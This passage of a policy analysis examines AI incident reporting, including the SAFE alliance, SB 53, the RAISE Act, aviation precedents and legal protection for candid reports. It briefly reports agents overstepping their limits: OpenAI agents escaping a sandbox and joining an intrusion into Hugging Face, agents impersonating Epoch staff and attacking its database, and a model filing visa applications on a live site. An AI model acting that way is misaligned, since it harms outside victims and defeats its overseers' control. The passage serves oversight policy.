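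Boitano's flight recorder also comes from a different part of aviation than ASRS, which mostly collects written accounts of near misses. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recovers the recorders and investigates under legal powers, and the airline can't decline to take part. SAFE would handle both kinds of event through one voluntary channel. That may suit a near miss, but an agent that has broken into another company is closer to a crash.

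SAFE also differs from ASRS in who reports. ASRS protects individual pilots who want to keep their licences, while SAFE's reports would come from companies, where lawyers and executives can edit an engineer's account or decide not to send it. Letting engineers file directly, with their identities removed, would bring SAFE closer to ASRS, its model.

Accascina's main concern is who gets the lessons. He wants reports to be confidential and lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved can't decide on alone. Otherwise, developers outside the alliance will repeat mistakes that its members already understand. He also wants public institutions from a wide range of countries involved before the pilot phase, because members will have settled the categories and working habits by the time it ends.

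### What cybersecurity companies already share

The alliance is counting on the security industry's decades-old practice of exchanging warnings between companies. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Banks, hospitals and power companies have their own information sharing and analysis centres, and California runs a state centre that exchanges threat intelligence with federal, local and private partners.

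This record is encouraging, but these centres mainly share facts about attackers, such as the address of a malicious server or the fingerprint of a harmful file. Sharing such facts makes a bank look vigilant. Under SAFE, the bank would be expected to disclose its own failures, for example that its agent broke into a supplier because nobody had limited the agent's permissions. The security industry has much less practice at sharing this kind of information.

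Even the easier kind of sharing has had legal protection. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits over threat information they shared in the prescribed way. Congress gave the act an expiry date, and it briefly lapsed in 2025. SAFE has no equivalent protection.

Leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with one another about flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. A company like Hugging Face, which mainly wants to know when someone else's agent is on its servers, would get little from an agreement among developers.

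### When the evidence reaches a court

Suppose the retailer's agent sends 300 customers' addresses to a stranger. The retailer preserves the logs and tells SAFE that its engineers had noticed two suspicious receipts in March but postponed the fix until after the spring sale. Other shops could learn a lot from that admission, but a lawyer for the 300 customers could also use it against the retailer.

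Under SAFE's draft, a company's preserved records could still be used against it. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff could request the records in a lawsuit. Hoefer makes the same point about regulators and prosecutors, who want to establish what a company knew and when.

Candid analyses probably create more of this new risk than raw logs do. A court can often demand the logs whether or not SAFE exists, and a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep them. An analysis is something the company creates voluntarily, and it organizes the damaging facts. After ordinary data breaches, companies often have lawyers direct the investigation to keep its findings confidential, and some investigators avoid writing a full report. SAFE's members could similarly limit their legal risk while still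 complying, by sending accurate reports that contain no useful information.

US aviation law also offers a partial solution to this problem. It keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would protect the retailer's explanation to SAFE and leave the logs available to the 300 customers. It shouldn't protect a company that lied in its report or made the same mistake three times.

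IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a deposit that developers pay before joining and get back in stages if they participate in good faith. The deposit needs no new law, but a company that expects to have something to hide can decline to join.

### The case for legal duties

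GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September, starts from the July intrusion and makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. SAFE's draft addresses many of the same issues, but applies only to companies that join.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest equivalent in SAFE |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Members report certain near misses |
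| Include training, evaluation and internal use | A simulated setting is no excuse for not reporting |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The exchange reviews cases, with no legal power to demand access |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Members preserve agents' identities |
| Specify the data that developers must keep | Nine categories of evidence |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | None |
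| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | A 90-day update and published recommendations |

Events most strongly support the third recommendation. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem, Mission Local reports. They still learned a good deal, including that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. But the public doesn't know what OpenAI's managers knew in May, and only someone with legal powers could compel the company to disclose it.

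California's experience shows that a reporting law isn't enough. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to LexBlog. The state legislature's summary describes critical safety incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

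The result is odd because tests with the safeguards switched off are among the most likely places for an agent to escape. A report is also of little use for alerting the state to an incident that has already caused $1 billion in damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stronger bill would have covered the intrusion. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed it and now wants SB 53 strengthened.

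European rules did more in this case, since OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that the rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A report that only a regulator sees would not make the retailer any safer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and it sets up an office to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Three days is a big improvement on California's 15, but the deadline applies only to incidents that count as critical.

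The US government has so far relied on its own demands and companies' promises. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process. No comprehensive federal AI law yet backs that demand. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

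Auditors could still do something that SAFE can't: if they can read a company's monitoring records, they might find an incident that it failed to report. This depends on the terms of their access, and the July investigation shows that a company can grant access and still exclude the most awkward questions.

### Reach against candour

Companies have disclosed a surprising amount voluntarily. In September, OpenAI started its own framework for reporting misalignment and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Anthropic reported to the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load.

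Smaller organisations have also been open about incidents. In October, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on Epoch AI's live website, where they impersonated Epoch's staff and tried to break into its database. Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was open because it knew the other would publish. He compares them with the insurers who paid for ship inspections long before governments required any, and expects the law to follow good practice in AI too.

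Neely's explanation also implies that voluntary disclosure is likely to fail when the victim hasn't noticed the attack or can't identify the operator. If an agent enters a small company's server and leaves unnoticed, the operator has no such pressure to disclose it. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

The law can cover companies that stay out of SAFE, but a badly designed penalty may not change what they do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. Suppose a candid report would add $5 million to a company's expected legal costs. The company would then save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be fined $1 million, and the fine is far from certain if nobody else knows about the incident. Lawmakers could raise the fine or reduce the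 legal costs of a candid report. Raising only the fine would encourage companies to report the bare minimum, and perhaps to look less hard for incidents.

The two sides disagree less if the law treats intrusions and near misses differently. An agent's entry into someone else's system is a fairly clear event with a victim who needs to act, so a duty to report it within days is reasonable. Near misses are harder to define. Gomez (2026) notes that the OECD found regulators and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. A company can't know what a court would call a near miss, so punishing every failure to report one would produce either silence or a flood of trivial reports. A protected voluntary channel, like ASRS in aviation, suits near misses better. Dixon and Frase (2024) studied reporting systems in other fields and argued for combining approaches in *An Argument for Hybrid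 AI Incident Reporting*.

SAFE could be that voluntary channel, but it would need an independent body to hold the reports and a law to protect them. The most serious incidents would also have to be reported to a government.

### Agents built on open models

The state laws put duties on companies that train the largest models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds spare small firms a lot of paperwork, but they don't account for an agent's tools and permissions, which also affect how much harm it can do.

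Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law misses agents built on open-weight models. The developer of such a model, like the small one used by the Toronto worm, can't see what people do with their copies, so it has nothing to report even if it wants to help. Matias and Zhang would base the reporting duty on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and extend it to everyone in the supply chain.

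If the retailer ran its refund agent on an open-weight model, no model provider would have a record of the doctored receipt. Only the retailer, its payment company and its other suppliers would have evidence. SAFE's draft handles this better than the state laws do because it invites deployers and tool providers to join and applies to both open and proprietary systems.

A criminal who runs a worm won't report it under any scheme, so information about such attacks has to come from victims. Many of them will be small organisations that have no lawyer on call and don't know whether an AI agent was involved. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. For the retailer, that might mean a single form it can complete in an afternoon, with the harness attaching the relevant logs automatically.
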